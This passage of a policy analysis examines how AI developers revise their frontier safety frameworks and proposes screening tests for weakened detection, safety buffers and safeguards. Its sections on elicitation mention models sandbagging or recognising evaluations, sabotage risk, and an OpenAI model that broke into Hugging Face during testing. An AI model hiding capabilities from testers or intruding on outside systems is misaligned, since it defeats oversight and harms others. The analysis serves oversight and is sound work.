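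A model could draft the list of changes to a safety framework, provided it works from the written rules and both texts rather than from memory. A program should confirm that every quoted passage appears in the source. Zhu ran 2,130 such checks, though they establish only that the quotations are genuine. A model from another company should then repeat the coding. People should read every row on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rows marked "kept", since any missed change would be in a row marked "kept".

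### Changes that a comparison of versions misses

This comparison works only if the screener has the right two documents, which a version label does not guarantee. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework originally covered models "that match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In March 2025, Meta replaced the file with one that had the same label but lacked the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a Meta model that only equalled its best competitors. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

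Zhu found nothing material in the other eight replaced files. Google DeepMind corrected a link in its own framework that same month, then added a page recording the correction and its date.

The remedy is to save the file regularly and compute a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if even one character does. Whenever the hash changes, the screener compares the texts, regardless of the label. Zhu recovered Meta's original file from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, but the archive may not have captured every file at the right moment.

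Companion documents can also make it unclear whether a commitment was removed or moved. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law. Two months later, version 3.0 of its main policy dropped a commitment to plan security audits. The company had expected these to include both a sampling-based audit of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu first labelled the commitment "removed", then changed the label to "relocated" because the compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not link the dropped commitment to the compliance framework.

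The new wording is vaguer, but the commitment may be easier to enforce because California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under its law. A screener should record both facts, since a reader can't tell from "relocated" alone whether the commitment binds less. To find such moves, the screener has to treat the framework and its companion documents as one text, and should look for accounts of revisions in all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on changes to the main policy since the previous report, including two revised thresholds.

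The comparison also fails if the old text is unavailable. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the company's portal offered only the latest version. The changelog entry for March 2026 lists revised risk tiers in all four risk categories, "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier texts, a reader cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter, or confirm that the framework already contained the sentence on security testing in February, when the main policy dropped its own.

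Anthropic's page of *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does keep the original wording of completed or significantly modified goals, with dates and an explanation. A similar archive for every framework and companion document would remove most of this problem. Some gaps of this kind could be deliberate, but nothing in Zhu's data shows intent.

### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The bill's framework requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing power.

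The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the California law does not define "material modification". A developer could take the phrase to mean a change that matters to the framework as a whole, in which case many of the single-commitment changes on Zhu's list would not qualify. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A seriously misleading changelog might violate that ban, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

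The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has no materiality test, so a company that has signed the code must include a changelog with every update, describing "how and why" the framework has changed and giving a version number and date. The company must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it. The public may see less, because signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

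Both regimes ask for reasons, so a bare list of changes would satisfy neither. A list with a version number, a date and a reason for each change would supply the explanation each requires, as long as the developer also delivered the updated framework on time. But a developer can also explain a revision in general terms, or describe its changes by theme, without identifying each commitment that changed. Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change with its direction. The strict silence rate was 60% in the three revisions published before California's law took effect and 67% in the five published afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement so far.

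In its compliance framework, Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which goes slightly further than California requires. The AI Office is better placed than any outside reader to draw up the full list, because it should receive every version from the companies that signed the code, including the parts they redact for the public.

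## Testing whether dangerous capabilities become likelier to go undetected

The detection question is whether a change could make a dangerous capability more likely to go unnoticed. A framework's other commitments depend on detection, because a capability threshold has no effect until someone finds that a model has crossed it.

### Three ways to miss a capability

Suppose a developer has built a model with a dangerous capability. To catch it in time, the framework must cover the model, the developer must test the model before it can do harm, and the test must find the capability. Let *c* be the chance that the framework covers such a model, *t* the chance that the developer tests a covered model in time, and *s* the chance that a timely test finds the capability. Then

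chance of a miss = 1 − *c* · *t* · *s*.

Each term is conditional on the one before, so the formula never counts the same failure twice. A model that the framework leaves out lowers *c*, however good the test would have been.

If *c* is 0.98, *t* is 0.95 and *s* is 0.90, the developer misses 16% of dangerous models, even though each step looks dependable. If *t* falls to 0.80, the miss rate rises to 29%, and it would still be 20% with perfect coverage and a perfect test. These numbers are invented, but the screener does not need real ones and only has to decide whether a change could lower *c*, *t* or *s*.

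| Part | Wording changes that could lower it |
|---|---|
| Scope (*c*) | Narrowing the definition of a covered model; exempting models derived from earlier ones; leaving out models used only inside the company; dropping a capability from the list |
| Timing (*t*) | Lengthening the interval between tests; raising the gain in capability that prompts a test; replacing a number with a judgement; moving a test from before release to after it |
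| Sensitivity (*s*) | Dropping a required technique or a minimum effort; testing a model that still refuses dangerous requests; letting one quick test settle the matter; removing checks for deliberate underperformance |

About a third of the material changes that Zhu found concern the scope of testing, its triggers and thresholds, or its methods. On the strict reading, developers did not announce 72% of the changes to methods, compared with 60% for triggers and thresholds and 46% for scope. Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

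### Which models the framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. Examples include every frontier model meant for outside release, major new agents (even those that only staff will use), and incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

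In a footnote to that last example, OpenAI says that if it distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model that it has found to be below a High threshold, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Distilling means training one model, usually a smaller one, on another's outputs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower material, and quantising stores its weights less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. "Safety measures" could mean only safeguards, but the footnote belongs to the list of what the framework covers, so it seems to exempt these models from the tests as well.

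The exemption is defensible because a developer may produce many derived models, and fully testing each one would take time away from the models that matter most. Quantising in particular rarely makes a model more capable.

Fine-tuning is different because people often use it to make a model better at something. OpenAI also writes in the same document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which gives reason to doubt that a derived model will stay close to its parent. The exception for significant increases is partly circular because the evidence of an increase would normally come from the tests that the footnote makes unnecessary. If the original tests missed a capability in the parent, there is also no second round of testing that might find it in the derived model.

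Zhu classes the footnote as a silent weakening because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions it. The footnote gets a "yes" on the screen because *c* could fall. An exemption limited to quantised models, or one that kept a quick automated test for every derived model, would be much easier to clear at the evaluation stage.

A revision can also remove a capability from a framework's scope. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. The only entry was cyber operations, which Anthropic committed to testing for before or after deployment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has neither the list nor a threshold for cyber operations. Zhu found no mention of the removal in Anthropic's account of the changes. Six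 months later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability.

Anthropic has also narrowed its coverage of internal models. Under version 3.0, its regular risk reports had to cover an internal model if the company determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Those risks included chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had limited this rule to risks from misaligned models and automated research. An internal model whose only significant added risk came from its knowledge of pathogens would have qualified in February but not in July, unless Anthropic was using it for large-scale autonomous research. The change may be sensible because fewer people can use an internal model, but the screen should still flag it because a thief could take the weights.

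### When the tests happen

Testing a model "before it can do harm" can mean testing it well before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing at the time. A test for hacking or sabotage by the model itself may come too late if staff have already started using the model. The release date matters more when the danger is weapons advice to the public.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute since the last one, so small improvements would eventually add up to a trigger. Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements also required an assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could call for one at any time. Testing and the decision that followed were "ideally" to take no more than about a month.

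The triggers had known defects. Anthropic called tracking effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another measure. It used calendar time for fine-tuning because it could not precisely measure the resulting gains.

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both triggers with a risk report every three to six months. The company does not publish one with each new model. It promised to publish a separate discussion when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model falls within the reports' scope.

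The longest scheduled gap is still six months, but version 3.0 drops the fourfold trigger. If a model made a fourfold gain two months after the last assessment, version 2.2 required a new one. Under version 3.0, the same gain may require nothing until the next regular report, unless Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable and releases it, or decides that an internal model is in scope. For an internal model, the 30 days run from that decision, not from the day staff begin using the model. Zhu notes that Anthropic announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

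Version 3.4 added a further delay by letting Anthropic's risk reports describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and expects the change to spare staff from rushing to add late developments. But if a model enters internal use the day after the cut-off, it could be about seven months before a regular report covers it.

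A separate update could fill the gap, but the comparison that triggers one has also changed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a newly released model with those in its latest risk report. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Each system card can therefore raise the baseline, and a run of modest gains might never count as significant. Small increases in risk at a nuclear plant can build up in the same way. Anthropic must still publish a risk report at least every six months, which limits how far these gains can accumulate between reports.

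How much an interval matters depends on how soon harm could follow. Suppose a capability is equally likely to appear at any point between two scheduled tests *T* months apart, and someone could use it to cause harm *h* months later. If *h* is shorter than *T*, then

*t* = *h* / *T*.

If *h* is two months, testing every three months would catch the capability in time in two cases out of three, and testing every six months would do so in one case out of three. If harm would take at least six months to follow, both schedules would always catch the capability in time. A developer that wants to test less often should therefore explain how quickly its models could cause each kind of harm.

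Promises about internal models may also be harder to enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the 30-day rule depends on the voluntary policy alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the compliance framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

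### How hard the testers try

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not draw it out. Drawing out a capability, which researchers call elicitation, can involve rewording the task, giving the model tools, or fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

OpenAI aims to approximate what a capable adversary could get a model to do. It tests at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It promises to match its elicitation effort to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. Even so, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

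Anthropic has changed its promises about elicitation twice. Its original policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The new rule could be stricter, since a determined attacker might use more than 1%, or looser, if staff underestimate the attacker. Outsiders can also no longer check the effort against a number. A screener cannot tell whether *s* rose or fell, so the change should go to the evaluation stage.

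The 2026 change is easier to classify because it allows Anthropic to do less, though its staff may work just as hard as before. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to test models without the safety training that could hide a capability. It also had to allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker, and to explain why its tests gave the results they did. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example.

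Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a test is inconclusive. Previously, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This protected against weak tests, because inconclusive results still led to stronger safeguards. The company now promises to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. A screener should treat the loss of such a default as a detection problem, even if every test stays the same.

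### What is known about missed capabilities

OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high recall", meaning that they identify most of the models that have a capability. The variable *s* measures this recall, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's specifies a value for it.

Measuring *s* requires models that are known to have the capability. Researchers could train models to hide a skill and see whether testers who don't know which models these are can find it. They could also retest old models with newer techniques and count what the first round missed. Either approach needs many models. If a test finds the skill in ten out of ten models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 successes out of 59. Variants of a single model provide less evidence, because a test that misses the skill in one will probably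 miss it in the others.

Companies have described how their tests fall short, but not how often. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts by the model, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. The company considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities low and began tracking such gaps.

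By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble drawing a conclusion even from completed tests. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone.

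Testers face a different problem if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it is still researching. It proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. A model that recognises tests could sandbag only when it is being tested. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that it might be underestimating both those capabilities and how often models recognise evaluations.

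This evidence is too limited to supply a value for *s*, and most of it comes from companies describing their own tests. It is still a reason to be suspicious of any revision that reduces elicitation effort or removes a check for sandbagging. A developer cannot easily show that a test could lose some sensitivity and still be adequate if nobody knows how much the test already misses.

OpenAI's process can also miss a dangerous capability if its automated tests are wrong. OpenAI runs these tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. It conducts slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model, when an internal safety group requests them. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability without requesting a deep dive. A screener should therefore look closely at any change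 that lets a developer rule out a capability from automated tests alone.

### Better tests, run less often

Revisions are hardest to judge when they replace a poor test with a better one that is run less often. Anthropic's 2024 change from testing every three months to every six was partly of this kind. Anthropic made the change to avoid rushed testing, so it could raise *s* by making the tests better but lower *t* by making them less frequent.

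Write *t′* and *s′* for the values after the change. If the scope stays the same, detection gets no worse as long as

*t′s′* ≥ *ts*.

Suppose *t* falls from 0.95 to 0.80. If the old test found half of the dangerous capabilities, the new one has to find about 59% to compensate, which a better method might well achieve. If the old test found 90%, the new one would have to find 107%, which is impossible. The trade can make sense when the old test was poor, but a developer with a good test should be reluctant to run it less often.

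Frequent testing can also give the developer several chances to find the same capability. If one test finds it 60% of the time and failures are independent, two tests find it 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a single better test. But failures often share a cause. A team that leaves out step-by-step prompting in March will probably miss the same capability in June if it runs the same test again. The second test then adds almost nothing, and the single better test is more likely to find the capability.

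In 2024, Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It later switched to assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, which Zhu codes as a weakening. Tying a test to launch could catch a new product earlier than a quarterly schedule would, but it does less for a model that staff use for months without launching it.

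A developer can often avoid the trade by keeping the quick test as a tripwire and adding the thorough one. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives can work this way, as could the preliminary and comprehensive assessments in Anthropic's version 2.2. If a developer still wants to drop the frequent test, the screener should answer "yes" because *t* could fall, and leave the question of whether the trade is worthwhile to the evaluation stage.

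### The question and the evidence for a "no"

The proposed wording is:

> Could this change make the developer more likely to skip testing a model that has a dangerous capability, to test it only after it could do harm, or to test it and miss the capability?

The screener answers separately for scope, timing and sensitivity. A "yes" or "cannot tell" on any of them sends the change to the evaluation stage. A "no" for an editorial correction needs only a sentence of explanation, but any other "no" needs evidence for each of the three that the change touches.

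To check whether a revision narrows the framework's scope, the developer should determine which of the models it released or used internally over the past year are covered by the old wording and which by the new. The new wording should cover every model that the old wording did. It should also cover foreseeable types of model that the developer has not built yet, because checking only past models would miss gaps that affect only future ones. The developer should also compare the capabilities it tests for under each version.

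To check timing, the developer can apply the old and new triggers to the history of its recent models, including the dates of training, first internal use and release. No test should fall later under the new rule than under the old one. If the new rule depends on a judgement such as "significantly more capable", the developer has to state how it would have judged each model, and why.

To test sensitivity, the developer should run the old and new methods on the same models, including some known to have the capability or something close to it. The new method should find everything the old one found, with at least as much elicitation effort and the same checks for sandbagging. If a change removes a technique, the developer needs to show that the technique never contributed to a finding or that a stronger one now serves the same purpose.

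A clean safety record is not enough to justify answering "no", because it would not show a capability that nobody has found or used. An assurance that staff already do more than the framework requires is not enough either, because they could stop without any further revision.

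## Testing whether safety buffers shrink

A developer can detect a dangerous capability and still be too late to act on it, because safeguards take time to build and models keep improving in the meantime. The safety buffer is there to provide that time. The proposed question is:

> Could this change shorten the distance between the warning threshold and the dangerous level, or make a longer distance necessary?

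The question covers the necessary distance because a revision can use up a buffer without moving either threshold.

### What a buffer has to cover

Suppose a model scores just below the warning threshold, so the developer carries on as usual. The model improves until the next test, which catches it. It then goes on improving while staff confirm the result and put safeguards in place. It may also have been more capable all along than the tests indicated. The buffer is large enough if

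*B* ≥ *g*(*T* + *R*) + *e*.

- *B* is the buffer, in doublings of capability. With a buffer of two doublings, the dangerous level is four times the warning threshold.
- *g* is the growth in capability, in doublings per month.
- *T* is the longest time between tests, in months.
- *R* is the response time in months, from the test to working safeguards.
- *e* is the measurement error, in doublings: how far a test could understate the model.

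Suppose capability doubles every four months, so *g* is 0.25. The developer tests every three months, needs two months to respond, and could be wrong by half a doubling. The table shows the buffer it needs and how that buffer changes if one of these numbers gets worse.

| Case | Calculation | Doublings needed | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 × (3 + 2) + 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
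| Tests every six months | 0.25 × (6 + 2) + 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Response takes five months | 0.25 × (3 + 5) + 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Error of a full doubling | 0.25 × (3 + 2) + 1 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Capability doubles every two months | 0.5 × (3 + 2) + 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

A fourfold buffer is enough at the starting point but too small in every other row, even though the developer's thresholds stay the same. Less frequent testing also makes a capability more likely to go unnoticed, which the detection question covers. The buffer question covers the risk that even a test that detects the capability may leave too little time to respond.

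Growth can also speed up without any revision. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with threefold yearly gains in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Together these increase effective scale ninefold a year, doubling it about every 3.8 months, which is close to the rate in the example. If progress were twice as fast, effective scale would grow 81-fold a year and double every 1.9 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the necessary buffer would rise from 3.5-fold to 8.8-fold.

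Anthropic chose those figures to illustrate a definition, not to report measurements. A developer applying the condition should measure growth on its own recent models, separately for each dangerous capability, because skill in biology may not improve at the same pace as skill in hacking. It should also use the current rate each time it revises its framework. Otherwise it could truthfully report that the buffer is unchanged even though faster growth has made it too small.

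A promise to pause reduces the buffer a developer needs. If training stops as soon as a test triggers an alarm, a model still in training gains little capability while the developer responds. Without a pause, the buffer must cover the whole response time. In the example, a developer that needed a year to build its safeguards would then require a buffer of 4.25 doublings, or about 19-fold. Anthropic therefore needs a larger buffer since dropping its pause commitment in version 3.0. The company now promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it remains free to pause at any time.

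Even during a pause, customers can make a released model more capable by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and so can a thief who has the weights. Anthropic included unspecified "headroom" for this in the October 2024 version of its policy, but conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

### From a sixfold buffer to "sufficiently far"

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer so that its tests would give a warning at slightly lower capability levels than the ones that concerned it. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The buffer was larger than this interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

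Even as written, the sixfold buffer was not especially generous. The fourfold testing interval is two doublings of effective compute and the buffer is about 2.6, which left roughly 0.6 of a doubling for growth during testing and for error. If effective compute doubled every four months, Anthropic would have had a little over two months to complete its tests, assuming they were perfectly accurate. If the tests could understate the model's capabilities by the equivalent of half a doubling, it would have had about ten days.

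Unlike a fixed calendar, tying the interval to progress limited growth between tests to fourfold, however fast Anthropic's models improved. The policy also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic anticipated that more dangerous models might need tests after every twofold increase, or a larger buffer.

When a test triggered a warning, Anthropic had to pause training unless the next level of security was ready. If the test proved too cautious, leaving more than a sixfold buffer, the company could write a new test, but it had to update the policy before resuming training.

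A year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month interval to six months, but kept the fourfold trigger. In the illustrative example, the longer interval adds 0.75 of a doubling to the necessary buffer. A sixfold buffer would still have been just enough to cover the total, but the policy no longer contained one. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold and informally forecast how much its test results would improve before the next round.

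Anthropic had reasons for the change. In its review of the first year, it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

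Anthropic had not fully met the aim described by the old figure, so removing it may have reduced real protection less than the wording suggests. But the figure also made it easier to tell when the company fell short. It is harder to show that a forecast that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is inadequate. The admission that nobody could measure the buffer was also a reason to make it larger.

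The 2024 version also contained a more concrete warning threshold for automated AI research: a model that could complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that point. The threshold is useful because outsiders can picture such tasks and argue about whether a model can do them, although Anthropic did not specify in the policy how far the threshold lay below the dangerous level. Anthropic also allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training when a model was just below a threshold. Such limits would have shortened the time when the buffer was thinnest, but the officer could decide whether to impose them.

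Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, took a similar approach with "early warning evaluations", tests meant to alert the company before a model reached a critical level. A buffer described by its purpose can adapt as tests improve. But to check whether it is large enough, a reader needs to know the testing interval, the response time and the expected growth.

By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced its numerical buffer with a case-by-case argument about how far a model was below a threshold, and had then dropped the general requirement to make that argument. These changes took less than three years. For automated research, the policy says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards.

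### Thresholds that lose their numbers

A developer can also make a buffer harder to measure by defining one end of it less precisely. Some of the 69 material changes that Zhu found in testing triggers and thresholds removed a numerical reference point. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described a threshold at which AI would be speeding up AI research "substantially", for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, compares progress with "historical rates" without giving a multiple or a range of years.

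Zhu codes this as a weakening, but the direction is less certain. The twofold figure was only an example, and under Zhu's rules dropping an example is not material unless it alters the underlying commitment. Without the figure, a strict reader could decide that a 50% increase was "substantial". The missing dates may matter more, since they were not an example. Suppose research ran at a steady pace until 2024 and has been 50% faster since. Once it reaches twice the old pace, it will have doubled against the 2020–2024 baseline but risen by only a third against recent years. If DeepMind counted those recent years as "historical", each acceleration would make the next one look smaller.

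A safety buffer can shrink even if the number in the threshold stays the same. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress in capabilities. Doubling productivity may not double progress, so the capabilities threshold would probably be reached later. Anyone who had relied on the productivity reading lost some warning time, even though Anthropic regarded the edit as a clarification.

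In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. Progress must now double relative to both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady pace might simply continue. That reasoning is sensible for that purpose, but a model in this situation could already be doing much of the research, and progress would jump if the other sources recovered. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

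A revision can also raise a threshold by replacing one benchmark with another. Suppose a framework requires action when a model scores 60% on one test, and a revision changes this to 60% on a different test. The threshold has risen if the new test is harder, but an outsider cannot tell without seeing the same models' scores on both. The developer should therefore publish those scores with the revision. xAI published no account of its June 2026 update, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes, including 24 weakenings. Readers have to compare the two texts to work out whether a replacement criterion is looser than the old one.

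### When nobody can measure the buffer

If a revision removes the number from a buffer, the screening stage should count that as a possible reduction, even if the new wording might turn out to be just as strict. When a reader could check the old buffer but cannot check the new one, nobody can rule out that it shrank, and doubtful changes belong in the evaluation stage. The condition also supports this. If a revision makes the location of the dangerous level uncertain by a further doubling, the error *e* rises by one, and the developer needs twice the buffer to be equally safe.

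A drawback of this rule is that the developers that were most specific at the start will face the most reviews, because a framework that never contained a number cannot lose one. A cautious legal department might therefore decide never to publish a figure. The problem could be widespread, since Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

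The screen can reduce this unfairness by requiring the same calculation whenever a revision affects a buffer, whether or not the old text contained a number. If a developer with only a verbal threshold starts testing less often, it must still estimate the buffer, the growth rate, the response time and the error. If it cannot, the answer is "cannot tell". A developer that adds a number for the first time should also explain how the number compares with its previous practice, because a precise threshold can still be too high.

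A buffer can be measurable without being a percentage or a multiple. Stelling and colleagues accept qualitative conditions as long as someone can check them, and a task that a model either can or cannot complete would qualify. They also recommend safety margins in thresholds because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. The condition handles such cases poorly because it assumes fairly steady growth. If a model can gain a capability in one jump, a buffer based on average growth will look safer than it is, so *g* should reflect the fastest jump seen in recent models.

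A developer may argue that the old number was wrong and that keeping it would be false precision. The developer may well be right, but it should make that case at the evaluation stage, where it has to support the claim with evidence.

### What nuclear regulators did about "margin of safety"

US nuclear regulators used a poorly defined buffer criterion for decades. A 1968 revision of the rule on plant changes required approval for any change that reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification", but did not define the margin or its "basis". According to the NRC's 1998 proposal, engineers build many margins into a plant, including cautious assumptions, spare equipment and allowances for instrument error. Operators and inspectors could disagree about which of these the rule protected.

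The proposal set out several ways to fix this. The NRC could control the inputs to the safety calculations, so that any less cautious assumption would need approval. But this would give ordinary inputs the same weight as the operating limits in the licence, even when other margins could absorb the change. Or it could control the results, by comparing a calculated value such as peak fuel temperature with its limit. One version would have required approval for any change that used up more than 10% of the gap between the two. The NRC could also delete the criterion and rely on the other criteria.

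NEI suggested replacing the margin with fixed limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. It argued that allowing "minimal" reductions made little sense because regulators had already built caution into the limits and plants routinely ran at or near them (Travers 1999, *Plans for Final Rule*). The NRC's staff liked the idea of fixed limits but thought NEI's version might be too narrow, so they proposed also covering the systems that protect the barriers.

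The final rule combined elements of both proposals. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), it replaced the margin criterion with the current criteria on barrier limits and methods of analysis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999), the agency's panel of outside safety experts, had wanted the limit criterion to also cover a likely reduction in margin. The final rule left this out, so an operator can use up some of the gap below a barrier limit without asking the agency for approval, provided the change passes the other criteria.

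A screening test for AI frameworks should copy the NRC's wording but keep the protection the advisers asked for. These frameworks have no approved baseline like the NRC's, so the buffer may be their only source of caution.

A safety framework should define both ends of the buffer and the method for measuring the distance between them, and treat a change to any of these as a change to the buffer. When the NRC added definitions to its rule, one commenter objected that every later reinterpretation would need a formal rule change, according to the final notice. For a safety framework, that requirement is an advantage. If the warning threshold appears only in an internal test plan, the developer can raise it without revising the framework, and the screen will not detect the change.

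A developer may find it easier to state the buffer in months. Dividing the condition by *g* gives

*B*/*g* ≥ *T* + *R* + *e*/*g*,

so the time a model takes to get from the warning threshold to the dangerous level must be at least the testing interval plus the response time plus an allowance for error.

Suppose a framework sets its warning threshold at completing half of a published set of tasks, and its dangerous level at completing half of a harder set. If models improve at their fastest recent pace, they take nine months to get from the first level to the second. The developer tests every three months, needs four months to respond and allows two for error, so the nine-month buffer is just long enough. A revision that moved testing to every six months would raise the total to twelve, and the developer would have to lower its warning threshold or respond three months faster.

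## Testing whether required safeguards are reduced

Early detection and an ample buffer only help if the framework then obliges the developer to protect the model. It may require filters against misuse, security for the weights, or a halt to release or training. The safeguard question covers all of these:

> Could this change let the developer train, use or release a dangerous model with less protection than the old text required?

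About a third of the material changes that Zhu found concern protection of this kind. Sixty alter what must follow from a test result, 34 concern security, and 69 concern other protective measures. Where developers published an account of the revision, on the strict reading they did not announce 53% of the changes to what must follow from a test result, 55% of the security changes, and 71% of the changes to other protective measures.

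### From "will" to "may"

Changing one verb can make a required safeguard optional. Before Google DeepMind widely releases a model that has reached a capability threshold, it must approve a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) promised that after release the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". Red-teaming means attacking the safeguards to find their weak points. In version 3.0, as Stelling and colleagues point out, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

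The new verb is two steps lower on Zhu's four-step scale of strength. The expected source of evidence also changed, from red-teaming to monitoring after release. Red-teaming can find a weakness before an attacker does, while monitoring often finds one that somebody has already used. If a red team got past the filters a month after release, DeepMind had to work the finding into the safety case and consider whether the case still held under version 2.0, but could leave the case as it was under version 3.0.

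The loss is smaller than it looks, because version 2.0 never required DeepMind to update the safeguards themselves, which "may be updated as well". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), keeps the weaker verb but sends material updates to an internal reviewer. The screener should still answer "yes", since DeepMind could now leave a released model's safety case outdated without breaching the framework.

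### A ban that became a condition

Meta's 2025 framework prescribed "Do not release" for models at its High threshold and "Stop development" for those at Critical. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, changes these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta lists both changes in its changelog. Meta's announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), dated a day later, calls the new version "more rigorous".

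Both descriptions have something to them, as a comparison of the High commitment on the six dimensions of material change shows.

| Dimension | 2025 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that exceed the most advanced ones | Models likely to surpass Meta's own or the leading models in a risk area, and any model above a set amount of training compute | Stricter |
| Trigger | "Significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, a possible route to catastrophe | The model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Unclear |
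| Actor | A leadership team approves release | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves it | More specific |
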